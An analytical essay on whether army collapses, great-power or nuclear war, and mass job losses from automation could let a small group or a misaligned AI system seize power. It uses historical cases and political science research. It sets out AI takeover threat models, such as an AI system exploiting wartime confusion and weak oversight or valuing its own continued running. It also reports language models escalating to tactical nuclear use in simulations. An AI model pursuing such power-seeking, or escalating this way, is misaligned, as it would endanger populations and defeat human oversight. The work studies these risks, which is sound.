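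Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had survived thirteen years of civil war with help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that governed much of Idlib province, began advancing on Aleppo. They took the city within days and Hama on 5 December. By 8 December they were in Damascus, Assad was on his way to Moscow, and soldiers had left their uniforms in the streets.

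Berlin in January 1919 looked at least as promising for revolutionaries. Germany had lost a world war, a sailors' mutiny had started a revolution that brought down the emperor, and the old army was breaking up as its men went home. On 5 January a huge crowd protested against the dismissal of the city's left-wing police chief, and armed demonstrators occupied the newspaper district. The Spartacists, who had just founded the German Communist Party, joined other radicals in a committee that declared the government deposed. The committee expected the garrison's support, but most of the troops stayed neutral, including the sailors it had counted on. The government, under the moderate Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, gathered loyal units and volunteers and retook the newspaper buildings within a week. Officers of one volunteer force then murdered the Spartacist leaders Karl Liebknecht and Rosa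 Luxemburg.

| | Kabul, 2021 | Damascus, 2024 | Berlin, 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and supply | Late or stolen wages; many posts short of food and ammunition | Very low pay; a 50% rise for career soldiers four days before the end | Old army dissolving; regular pay and food for new volunteers |
| Trust in leaders | Low; Ghani often replaced commanders | Low; Assad left without warning most of his officials | Mixed; officers distrusted Ebert but feared the communists more |
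| Foreign backing | American troops and contractors leaving | Russia busy in Ukraine, Hezbollah badly weakened, Iran withdrawing personnel | No foreign army supporting either side |
| Expectations about other units | Surrenders spread from post to post | Each lost city suggested that the next would fall | Most of the garrison neutral, but some units visibly ready to fight |

Foreign backing had a less obvious effect than the table suggests, because a government that relies on it can be badly weakened by losing it. Ebert's government had no foreign army to lose, and it survived. The Afghan army had come to rely on American air support and on contractors who maintained its aircraft, so it lost much of its ability to fight when they left. Afghan soldiers could also see from the withdrawal that the government's strongest supporter no longer expected to be there. In 2022 the US government's inspector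 general for Afghan reconstruction called the withdrawal the single most important factor in the collapse.

The cases differed most clearly in what soldiers expected of one another. Afghan and Syrian units could see the rest of the army giving way and had little reason to be the last to fight. In Berlin, the revolutionary committee spent 6 January in discussion while a crowd of its supporters waited in the cold and eventually went home. It never convinced soldiers that its victory was certain, which Singh calls "making a fact". It also lacked an institution like the one the Bolsheviks had used to win over Petrograd's garrison. Germany's national congress of workers' and soldiers' councils had backed Ebert's policy in December by voting heavily to hold elections.

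Ebert needed only a few thousand men who would fight, because most of the armed men in Berlin did nothing. This makes it more plausible that a few disciplined units could have saved Kerensky in 1917. The attacking forces are also evidence against the idea that a small vanguard can seize power. The Taliban had tens of thousands of fighters, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had years of experience running a territory, and the Spartacists, who were the closest of the three to a vanguard, lost.

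Whether soldiers are conscripts or volunteers doesn't determine whether an army will abandon its government either. In *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions*, Barany (2013) argues that conscripts are more likely than volunteers to sympathise with a popular revolution. He lists successful revolts against conscript armies, from Serbia in 2000 to Egypt in 2011, and failed ones against professional armies, such as Burma's in 2007. But he counts Iran's army in 2009 as professional, although Iran has conscription. The Afghan army collapsed even though it consisted of volunteers. Volunteers may be more willing than conscripts to shoot at a crowd but no more willing to die for a government they expect to fall.

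Violence may also change how soldiers abandon a government. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) found in *Disaggregating Defection* that soldiers were more likely to desert or change sides during violent campaigns. Nonviolent campaigns were more likely to lead soldiers to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, and more likely to cause large shifts in loyalty overall. An armed vanguard may therefore attract deserters, but it may also frighten off many soldiers who would quietly have let an unarmed crowd through.

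### How an elite split feeds desertion

A soldier who disobeys is in less danger if a general, minister or elected leader has disobeyed first. That person may protect him afterwards, and he can tell himself that he is following a legitimate authority. Tilly similarly argues that armed forces are more likely to defect, waver or stay neutral when established political figures are among their opponents. Yeltsin's position gave Soviet officers an alternative authority to follow in 1991.

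Desertion can also widen the split among elites. As units desert, governors and ministers have more reason to make their own deals with the rebels, and news of those deals reaches other units. Afghanistan's elite had divided long before its army collapsed. In March 2020, Ghani and his main rival, Abdullah Abdullah, held competing presidential inaugurations on the same day.

Izhogin and Korotayev (2025), in *Impact of the Split of Elites*, compared unarmed revolutions from 2000 to 2013. In their cases, a simultaneous split among civilian and security elites was sufficient for success but not necessary. If only one of the two groups split, the revolution needed supporters from across the political spectrum to succeed. However, they count neutrality among senior officers as a split, and it isn't very surprising that a government falls when its officials desert it and its generals won't defend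 it. The study also leaves out armed revolts, so it provides little evidence about a vanguard's chances.

Elites can split while the army stays intact, as happened in the United States in January 2021. Armed forces can also start to break down without an elite split. No major faction had publicly broken with Assad when his army began to fall apart, and the German mutinies of 1918 began among ordinary sailors. Still, an elite split makes it much easier for people lower down to abandon the government.

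Rulers often try to prevent such splits with coup-proofing, which means arranging the security forces so that no officer can easily overthrow the ruler. They may promote loyal relatives, for example, or create rival forces that watch each other. But these measures can backfire. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that security forces were more likely to defect from regimes that had used a broad set of them, which helps explain why some regimes look very stable and then collapse quickly. Research described in Peace Science Digest suggests that forces with separate, specialised jobs tend to be more satisfied and more confident of winning, whereas forces that exist to check one another build up grievances. According to the political scientist Theodore McLauchlin, cited in Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II*, soldiers who can't stage a coup may start a civil war instead.

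Syria supports both sides of this debate. In a 2011 article that Rasler and colleagues quote, Barany listed it among the countries where soldiers had stuck with the regime and the regime had survived. Assad's coup-proofed forces kept him in power for another thirteen years, then collapsed in less than two weeks.

### What a collapse requires, and who can see it coming

In Petrograd, Kabul and Damascus, the government fell because the armed units within reach of the capital stopped fighting for it, and they did not have to join the rebels. Such a refusal to fight seems almost necessary for a small group to seize power when the soldiers are human, but automated forces cannot desert. Someone must also be ready to take over. Chorley thought that a spontaneous mass rising would fail without competent leadership, as happened in Berlin when the crowd went home.

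The other conditions seem only to raise the risk that a government falls. Germany's new government survived even though the country had just lost a war, while Batista's government fell without a defeat by another country. Tilly explains that defeat is still so dangerous because it leaves a country full of weapons and trained men, with nobody sure who controls them. In Berlin, though, the government also drew volunteers from among those men. Unpaid wages, distrust of leaders, an elite split and the loss of a foreign backer all make desertion more likely, but governments have survived each of them.

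American inspectors had reported for years on the Afghan army's missing soldiers and its dependence on contractors. Outsiders therefore had plenty of warning that the army was weak, but much less idea when it would collapse. On 11 August 2021, Reuters reported a US intelligence assessment that Kabul could fall within 90 days, and it fell four days later. In Syria, many governments expected Assad to stay in power, and the Arab League had readmitted his government in 2023.

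Better data would help, and *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) provides a new dataset. But Barany doubts that any model can replace detailed knowledge of a particular army, because the importance of each factor changes from case to case. Granovetter's example also suggests that even someone who knew the average soldier's mood exactly could not tell whether an army would hold together, because the result can depend on a single unit that may not know what it will do until others begin to leave.

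## Whether great-power war could open the way

War has the clearest historical record of any crisis that might leave a strong state vulnerable to a small group. Petrograd's garrison stopped obeying the Russian government in the third year of the First World War, and German sailors mutinied in the war's last weeks. Most governments that go to war keep control of their armies, though, so it is useful to compare the wars that brought governments down with those that didn't.

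### What defeat does to a government

Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992), in *War and the Fate of Regimes*, examined every country that took part in an international war between 1816 and 1975. They studied violent regime changes that began inside the country, excluding governments that a foreign army removed. The risk of such a change depended on whether the country had started the war or been its target, whether it won or lost, and how heavy its losses were.

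Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, followed 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003 and separated regular exits from office, which follow the country's rules, such as losing an election or reaching a term limit, from irregular ones, which break the rules and are usually coups, revolts or assassinations. Defeat in a war, or in a crisis that stopped short of war, raised the risk of an irregular exit but had no clear effect on the risk of a regular one. Within a year of losing office, 8 percent of leaders who left by a regular exit were in exile, in prison or dead, compared with 80 percent of those who left by an irregular one.

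Goemans's explanation resembles the coordination problem soldiers face when they consider deserting. A lost war is public, so an officer who has lost faith in the government can assume that many others have too, and that few will resist a coup. Officers who fought badly also have private reasons to act, because governments often reorganise a defeated army and a coup might save their careers. After Turkey defeated Greece in 1922, for example, Greek officers forced King Constantine I off the throne.

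Fear of this kind of exit can also prolong a war. Goemans argued in earlier work that German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing, because of what they expected to happen to them if they lost office. A leader who faces ruin either way has little to lose from another year of war, but the army may disintegrate during that year.

All this supports the first premise, that war helped vanguards to win, but it concerns leaders and regimes more than states. Most irregular removals of leaders are carried out by people who already command troops, which a vanguard outside the army doesn't. The state also tends to survive when its leaders fall. Argentina's military rulers lost the Falklands War in 1982 and handed over to an elected government the following year, but the ministries and armed forces carried on much as before. Goemans also found that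 leaders of richer and more populous countries were less likely to be removed irregularly, and all three great powers have large populations.

Beissinger's finding that war had no clear effect on urban revolutions could still be consistent with these results. If only defeat is dangerous, the average effect across defeats and victories could easily be close to zero.

Countries that start wars have also become less likely to win them. The political scientists Lindley and Schildkraut found that such countries won more than 70 percent of their wars before 1900, but only about a third since 1945. A great power that attacked in the hope of a quick victory could therefore be risking its own regime.

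The damage is worse when a foreign army removes the government. According to an essay on the history website Bunk, more than 40 percent of countries where outsiders imposed a new regime had a civil war within ten years. One reason is that the old rulers often keep fighting. After Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, Khmer Rouge leaders escaped with many of their fighters to the jungle near the borders and waged a ten-year insurgency. Some of these countries would probably have had a civil war anyway, since outsiders often intervene where a government is already in trouble.

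### Why war often strengthens a state

Tilly is best known, however, for arguing that war strengthened states, which he summed up as "war made the state, and the state made war." In his account of European history, rulers had to pay for armies or lose their land to rivals who could. To raise the money, they had to count their subjects, tax them and borrow, and the offices they set up to do this outlasted the fighting.

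During the Second World War, the number of Americans paying federal income tax rose from about four million in 1939 to more than forty million in 1945. The Soviet Union lost millions of soldiers in the second half of 1941, but it moved whole factories eastward, and in 1942 it built more tanks than Germany.

The public may also rally to a government under attack. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, fewer than 40 percent of Ukrainians told pollsters they trusted President Volodymyr Zelensky. A few months later, about 90 percent did. But Goemans found no sign that such rallies protect leaders in general. Leaders whose countries were targeted in a conflict were about as likely to lose office as leaders at peace.

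Leaders who started a conflict were safer, perhaps because they could choose the moment or use the war to get rid of disloyal officers. Uganda's dictator Idi Amin seems to have invaded Tanzania in 1978 largely to deal with his own mutinous regiments, but Tanzania's army took his capital the following year.

Tilly's argument that war strengthens states covers centuries and mostly describes the states that survived, so it gives little reason to expect that any particular government will survive a war. A state can even grow stronger in some ways while its regime gets weaker. Russia's factories were making far more shells in 1916 than in 1914, yet the Tsar fell a few months later.

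Iran is the most recent test. Its regime looked vulnerable even before the war, because its security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and their first strikes killed several senior commanders and Ali Khamenei, who had led the country since 1989. Within about ten days, the clerics who choose the leader had named his son Mojtaba to succeed him. The Revolutionary Guards, a separate force that protects the regime, kept firing missiles and drones until a ceasefire in April, and no large unit openly changed sides in those weeks.

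So killing a country's leaders does not by itself create an opening that anyone can use. The war is weaker evidence about armies, because it was fought mainly from the air. Iranian soldiers had no advancing enemy to surrender to and no front to desert, so we can't infer how they would have behaved in a long ground war.

### What nuclear weapons change

The wars that broke armies in the past took years. Russia fought for two and a half years before the Tsar fell, and Germany fought for more than four before its sailors mutinied. During that time soldiers went hungry, lost their trained officers and learned how many of their comrades also wanted to go home. A full nuclear exchange could destroy both sides' capitals and main bases within hours, before most units could decide whether to desert.

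A nuclear war might well leave some opening for an AI system to seize power, because military units outside the targeted areas would obey whichever commander they could reach, and some would obey nobody. But there would be much less of a state to take over, and many of the power supplies, chips and data centres that an AI system needs would be gone. A system whose goals required it to keep running would therefore have strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war, unless it could rely on equipment in places that were not hit.

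Nuclear weapons also make a long war of conquest between great powers much less likely. No enemy has ever occupied the capital of a nuclear-armed state. A limited war, perhaps at sea or on an ally's territory, could still last for months and end badly for one side.

Russia came close to showing what that could lead to in June 2023, sixteen months into its invasion of Ukraine. Yevgeny Prigozhin led the Wagner Group, a private army that the Russian state had paid and armed. His men seized a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. Hardly any ground troops tried to stop it. Prigozhin called off the march within a day, about 200 kilometres from the capital, in exchange for a promise of safety. He died in a plane crash two months later.

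During the Wagner mutiny, a great power was unable for a few hours to use most of its army against a few thousand rebels on its own soil. That is better evidence for the argument about AI than anything from Iran. But Wagner was much stronger than a typical vanguard, with experienced soldiers, armoured vehicles and years of state funding. No senior official publicly joined the mutiny either, so there was no open split in the elite to give hesitating soldiers someone else to follow.

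### How AI could make such a war likelier

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war is wasteful, there should always be some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He gave three reasons why even rational governments might fail to reach one. Each side may have private information about its own strength and an incentive to bluff. They may be unable to make promises that the other side can believe. Or they may be fighting over something that can't be divided, though Fearon thought this was rarely the real cause.

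Rapid AI progress makes promises especially hard to believe. Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1 unit a year for the next ten years. In a war, each would lose 1 unit from the fighting, and the winner would keep the whole prize. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units to each. Splitting the prize evenly is worth 5 units to each, so both should prefer peace.

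Now suppose that, from next year, AI will give one of them a 90 percent chance of winning. It could then expect 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 of the remaining 9 units from fighting, so it will not accept less. That leaves its rival at most 1.9 units after this year. Even if the rising state gave up this year's entire unit, the rival would get only 2.9, compared with 4 from attacking now. The rising state would willingly promise an even split for all ten years to avoid being attacked, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

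With these numbers, the rival attacks only if each side's losses from a war would be less than about 1.55 units. The losses from a nuclear war would normally far exceed the value of whatever the two sides were arguing about, which helps explain why nuclear powers have tolerated large shifts in the balance of power. AI could change this if the weaker side believed its survival was at stake, or if either side thought it could attack without suffering retaliation.

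*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers how war might follow from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system might help a state find its enemy's submarines, track its mobile missile launchers or build defences that could stop a retaliatory strike. That state would then have what the paper calls a strategic monopoly, with its rivals at its mercy. The paper also points out that fear of a rising rival has led people to consider extreme measures before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

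Fearon himself is sceptical. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think espionage would soon wipe out any lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that states might be quick to attack in a crisis even if their fear of a first strike was unjustified. This seems right, since the rival in the example acts on what it expects to happen next year, and that expectation could be wrong.

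AI also adds to the private information in Fearon's account. Inspectors can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. One state might also have secretly hacked the other's weapons, and both could then go to war expecting to win.

AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help to monitor arms-control agreements, allow states to make binding commitments, and avoid some of the errors that frightened people make. These benefits may come too late, though, because governments can start to fear a rival's AI as soon as they hear about it but would probably need years of experience before they trusted an AI system to check a treaty.

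Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals would disrupt the project, perhaps first by covertly spoiling a training run and, as a last resort, by attacking the data centres. Since every state knows this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are fairly easy to damage. To keep the deterrence stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more open to outside scrutiny.

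In the example above, sabotage would be attractive to the weaker state because it stops the shift in power with much less harm than war. But that advantage could also tempt states to use it more readily, and a state whose data centres have just been attacked must decide whether it is now at war. It is also hard to say what should count as a bid for dominance. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which everyone can recognise, a dangerous training run may look much like a company preparing its next product. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and list setting thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

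The threat of sabotage is meant partly to stop a reckless government from building an AI system it can't control, and it might work. But carrying out the threat could start a war that gives such a system a chance to seize power.

### When language models play the leaders

Governments might also come to rely on AI for advice during a crisis. Researchers have studied what AI might advise by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put models in charge of eight fictional nations. All five models they tested tended to escalate, but those models are long out of date.

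Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more detailed simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with two models leading rival nuclear powers in each of 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

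In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, although some temporarily reduced the level of violence. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. GPT-5.2 was generally restrained in games without a fixed end but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

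The models played only 21 games, and no real cities were at stake. Newer systems have since replaced all three models. The effect of deadlines may be more useful than the 95 percent figure, because real crises often have deadlines. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was cautious.

These results matter only if governments closely follow AI systems' advice or let them make decisions. Several countries have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so, because automation might appeal to a weaker state that was falling behind. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions.

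### Smaller wars, and the authority they give to AI

Other people's conflicts can also draw great powers into war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) examines this danger along with two others. The conflicts it covers include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state. Most writers on AI and war assume that these are a much smaller source of catastrophic risk than a war between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues considered whether the gap might be less than a factor of ten. They don't calculate the ratio, because they don't estimate the risk from great-power war. Instead, they test whether smaller wars could plausibly contribute enough risk to make the usual assumption doubtful.

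They start by mapping the steps that could lead from a smaller war to a catastrophe. Where the evidence allows, they turn the steps into quantities that can be multiplied together. They then use case studies and earlier research to judge whether AI would raise or lower each quantity, and express their confidence in the terms British intelligence analysts use, such as "likely" and "highly likely". When they call an increase likely, they make no claim about its size.

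The estimate for direct escalation is the rate of smaller wars multiplied by three proportions: the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that escalate towards a direct clash, and the share of those in which attempts to calm things down fail. To take an invented example, if there are 60 smaller wars, great powers back opposite sides in a tenth of them, a fifth of those escalate, and efforts to calm them fail one time in twenty, the expected number of great-power wars is 60 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.06. If AI made those efforts fail one time in ten and nothing else changed, the expected number would double.

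The main evidence against this worry is the Cold War. Kempkey and colleagues count dozens of proxy wars in that period, none of which led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They think the danger was high throughout and that leaders managed it, sometimes barely. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. Kempkey and colleagues also cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally. In 41 percent of them, the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating.

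Cold War leaders usually had hours to make decisions, and they had reliable ways to talk to each other. They also had some distance from their proxies, so they didn't have to treat every clash as their own. Kempkey and colleagues worry that automated weapons will leave less time and that AI-generated disinformation will make crisis communication harder.

The lack of any proxy war that escalated into a great-power war is weaker evidence than it looks. If fifty proxy wars passed without escalation, the true risk could still be as high as about 6 percent for each. The count is also zero only if China is not considered a great power, because Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, in a war that had begun between two Korean governments. But neither the Chinese nor the American government came close to falling as a result, so a great-power war need not give an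 AI system an opening to seize power.

Kempkey and colleagues conclude that proxy wars are "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of great-power war as AI advances, though perhaps not by much. They consider the South China Sea the most urgent case, because a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could bring in the United States under its defence treaty with the Philippines. They also take seriously the view that proxies help great powers avoid fighting each other. Russia acted through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much more dangerous only when it sent its own army in 2022.

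Smaller wars could also raise the risk more slowly, by unsettling alliances and serving as testing grounds for new weapons. In 2024 there were 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that fighting in places like Ukraine speeds the development of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones have so far seemed to help defenders more than attackers. They think smaller wars probably also increase the expected harm from terrorism, mainly because fighters learn skills they can use elsewhere.

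Their third topic, loss of control, is the most speculative and the most relevant to a misaligned AI system. A government at war may use AI systems before they have been properly tested. It may also give them more information and more power to issue orders, and supervise them less, especially if a long war has left it short of capable officials. If something then goes wrong, people may struggle to notice it in the confusion, to work out which system is responsible, or to reach the machines and shut them down.

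Kempkey and colleagues give no numerical estimates for any of this because they think the evidence is too thin. The argument depends on the governments and armed groups in these wars having very capable AI systems, and on safety making those systems slower or less useful. It also depends on commanders choosing speed over reliability. They might not, since they have strong reason to want predictable weapons when their soldiers rely on them.

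If the argument is correct, however, war could help a misaligned AI system even where no army disintegrates. The Bolsheviks needed Petrograd's garrison to stop obeying the government. An AI system that already relayed orders, chose targets and ran supplies would depend much less on what the soldiers decided. Some of that work is now partly automated. Kempkey and colleagues report that Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and identifies about 12,000 Russian targets a week, or more than 1,700 a day, which leaves people little time to check each one.

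Kempkey and colleagues think the pressure to hand authority to AI systems would be greatest in fragile states, whose institutions wear out fastest. Few of those are among the "states that matter" in the second premise. A great power at war with another would be under similar pressure. It would have far more capable systems to put in charge, but also more trained people left to supervise them.

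## Whether job losses from automation could open the way

A government can lose its army's support if it can't pay its soldiers, or if they sympathise with the people they are supposed to control. Mass automation might lead to this. Workers would lose their jobs and stop paying income tax, so the government would cut spending and people would protest. The elite would split over who should bear the losses, and the soldiers would eventually stand aside because they were unpaid or unwilling to act against the protesters.

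The evidence is strongest for the middle of the chain from job losses to an AI seizing power. Deep spending cuts in Europe have coincided with more protest, and financial crises have changed how people vote. Evidence that economic trouble leads to coups comes mostly from poor countries. AI had not caused mass unemployment by December 2026.

### Jobs and layoffs in late 2026

American unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, but this was not because employment rose. The labour force shrank by a million, and about 120,000 fewer people were in work. Still, there is no sign of mass unemployment among graduates, who do much of the office work that AI is good at. Their unemployment rate fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent.

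Employers blame AI for more of their layoffs than they used to. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce. It counted 75,321 in November, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Companies attributed 28 percent of these cuts to AI, compared with about 3 percent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). From January to November, the firm counted 142,393 AI-related cuts, or 21 percent of all cuts, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report. But employers announced 41 percent fewer cuts overall than in the same months of 2025.

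These numbers are tiny compared with the normal turnover of American jobs. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September alone, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Eleven months of announced AI cuts come to less than a tenth of that one-month total.

Counts like this could be too high or too low. The bank Goldman Sachs separately counted 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that Goldman's figure misses hiring freezes and jobs that companies never advertise, and Challenger's count of announced cuts has the same gap. But companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. It also estimates that construction linked to data centres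 has added 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than the normal trend would have, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Goldman expects larger losses later. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers during the transition. If that many Americans lost their jobs at once and found no others, unemployment would reach nearly 13 percent, about half the 1933 level. Briggs expects the losses to be spread out over time, but unevenly, because he found that automation does little damage to employment in good times and much more in downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. If AI follows this pattern, many of the losses will come when tax revenue is already falling.

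Others doubt the losses will be so large. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to do more checking and supervision as AI takes over the core tasks of their jobs. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Eighteen months later, unemployment was lower than when he made the prediction, but the period he gave runs until 2030.

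### From lost wages to lost revenue

Taxes on personal income and payrolls provide more than four-fifths of American federal revenue. When a company replaces an employee with software, some of the wage it saves becomes profit, which the federal government taxes at 21 percent. If the government had been collecting 30 cents on each dollar of wages, it would lose 9 cents on every dollar that moved from wages to profit, and it might have to pay unemployment benefits as well.

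Losing jobs to automation is a much milder problem for tax revenue than losing as many in a slump. In a slump the country produces less, so there is less to tax. Automation should raise production, and a government with a good tax administration can collect more from profits if it has the political will. Countries that lose the jobs without gaining the profits would be in the most trouble. The Philippines, for example, has well over a million people working in call centres and similar services, and much of the profit from automating them would go to foreign companies. The United States and China can tax their own AI companies. So the loss of revenue would probably be worst outside the "states that matter" in the second premise.

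This matters when interpreting the historical studies of unrest, because almost all the hard times they cover were periods when output fell or grew slowly.

### Budget cuts and unrest

In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth compared government budgets in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008 with unrest reported in the *New York Times*. They counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempts to overthrow the government. The average country had fewer than 1.4 such events in years when spending rose, 2.7 when the government cut spending by more than 3 percent of GDP, and about 4 when it cut spending by 5 percent or more. Tax rises had little effect on unrest.

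Larger spending cuts still went with more unrest after Ponticelli and Voth took account of economic growth, population, the type of regime and earlier unrest. The average was 0.72 events per 10 million people, and a cut 2.5 percentage points larger went with 0.16 more. Economic decline mattered less than the cuts. In a country of 10 million people whose economy is shrinking by 2 percent, raising the spending cut from 1 to 10 percent of GDP increases the predicted number of events from 0.1 to 1. If the cut stays at 1 percent but the economy shrinks by 10 percent, the prediction rises only to 0.27. A government that kept paying benefits while AI replaced workers might therefore avoid much of the unrest.

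Governments often cut spending because a crisis is already under way, and the crisis, rather than the cuts, could bring people onto the streets. To address this, Ponticelli and Voth isolated the part of each country's cuts that could be predicted from its neighbours' earlier budget policies, which governments tend to copy. These predicted cuts were also associated with more unrest. But the method works only if neighbours' policies affect unrest solely through the country's own budget. Beissinger's finding that revolutions come in international waves gives some reason to doubt that, since a protest against cuts in one country can inspire protests in the next.

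A bigger problem for the argument about AI is that riots, demonstrations and strikes accounted for most of the effect. Attempts to overthrow the government were rare, averaging about one every 18 years in each country. Ponticelli and Voth also found the link only in democracies, where voters can remove a government without a revolt.

### Financial crises and coups

Financial crises have done more political damage than ordinary recessions. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016), in *Going to Extremes*, studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30 percent on average, for example from 10 percent to 13. Parliaments became more divided, and governments had smaller majorities. Anti-government demonstrations almost tripled and riots doubled. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect,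 and most of the changes faded within ten years.

A divided parliament may be slow to deal with the next problem, and an extreme party may win office. Neither outcome puts a small armed group in control of the state. Beissinger also found no effect of financial crises on whether revolutions broke out.

AI could cause a financial crisis even if it replaced few workers. Companies around the world are spending more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026, according to Lichtenberg, and some are borrowing heavily to do it. If AI doesn't earn the profits investors expect, the losses could spread to lenders and pension funds. Such a crash would weaken governments, but it would also leave AI companies with less money to train new systems. Goldman forecasts 2.4 percent growth and no recession in 2027.

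Research on coups links economic trouble to the seizure of power more clearly, but mainly in poor countries. *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) covered 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. Coups were also more common when growth was slow, though fear of a coup can itself deter investors and slow growth. *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups* (Kim, 2016) addressed this problem by using rainfall and temperature, which affect the economy but are outside plotters' control. It found that coup attempts became more likely when bad weather reduced growth.

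Weather affects the economy most where many people farm, so Kim's result is weak evidence about a country like the United States. Rich countries also start with a much lower risk of a coup. If a slump doubled the risk in one of the richest, it would still be less than a tenth of what the poorest faced in a normal year.

### Germany and the United States in the 1930s

The Great Depression is the closest precedent for the unemployment that some people expect from AI. Industrial output fell by more than 40 percent in Germany and the United States. At the worst point, about a quarter of American workers and nearly a third of German workers had no job.

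Germany's coalition government under Chancellor Hermann Müller broke up in March 1930 because its parties could not agree on how to pay for unemployment insurance. President Paul von Hindenburg then allowed a new chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, to rule by emergency decree, and Brüning cut spending and raised taxes. The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) found that the party did better in districts where the cuts and tax rises were more severe. The unemployed were more likely to turn to the Communists.

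Germany had therefore gone through most of the steps from lost jobs to a divided elite, but no small group seized power by force. Adolf Hitler had tried to do so in Munich in November 1923, but the Bavarian police stopped his march with gunfire. Ponticelli and Voth count five attempts to overthrow the German government that year, including his. By the end of 1932 his stormtroopers outnumbered the German army by about four to one, yet he waited for Hindenburg to appoint him. In December an army officer, Eugen Ott, warned the cabinet that the troops could not cope with a Nazi and a Communist rising during a general strike. The following month, conservative politicians who thought they could control Hitler persuaded Hindenburg to make him chancellor. The army and the civil service continued to work, now under his government.

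Americans turned to the established opposition. Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, won the 1932 presidential election with 57 percent of the vote, while the Communist candidate got 0.3 percent. The army's loyalty had faced a small test that summer, when thousands of unemployed First World War veterans camped in Washington to demand early payment of a bonus that Congress had promised them. On 28 July soldiers obeyed orders to drive the veterans out, using cavalry, tanks and tear gas.

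The two slumps were too similar in size to explain the difference. Germany had lost a war, its democracy was little more than a decade old, and several of the president's advisers wanted to end it. The United States had none of these problems. Brüning's cuts probably made things worse, but two countries are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

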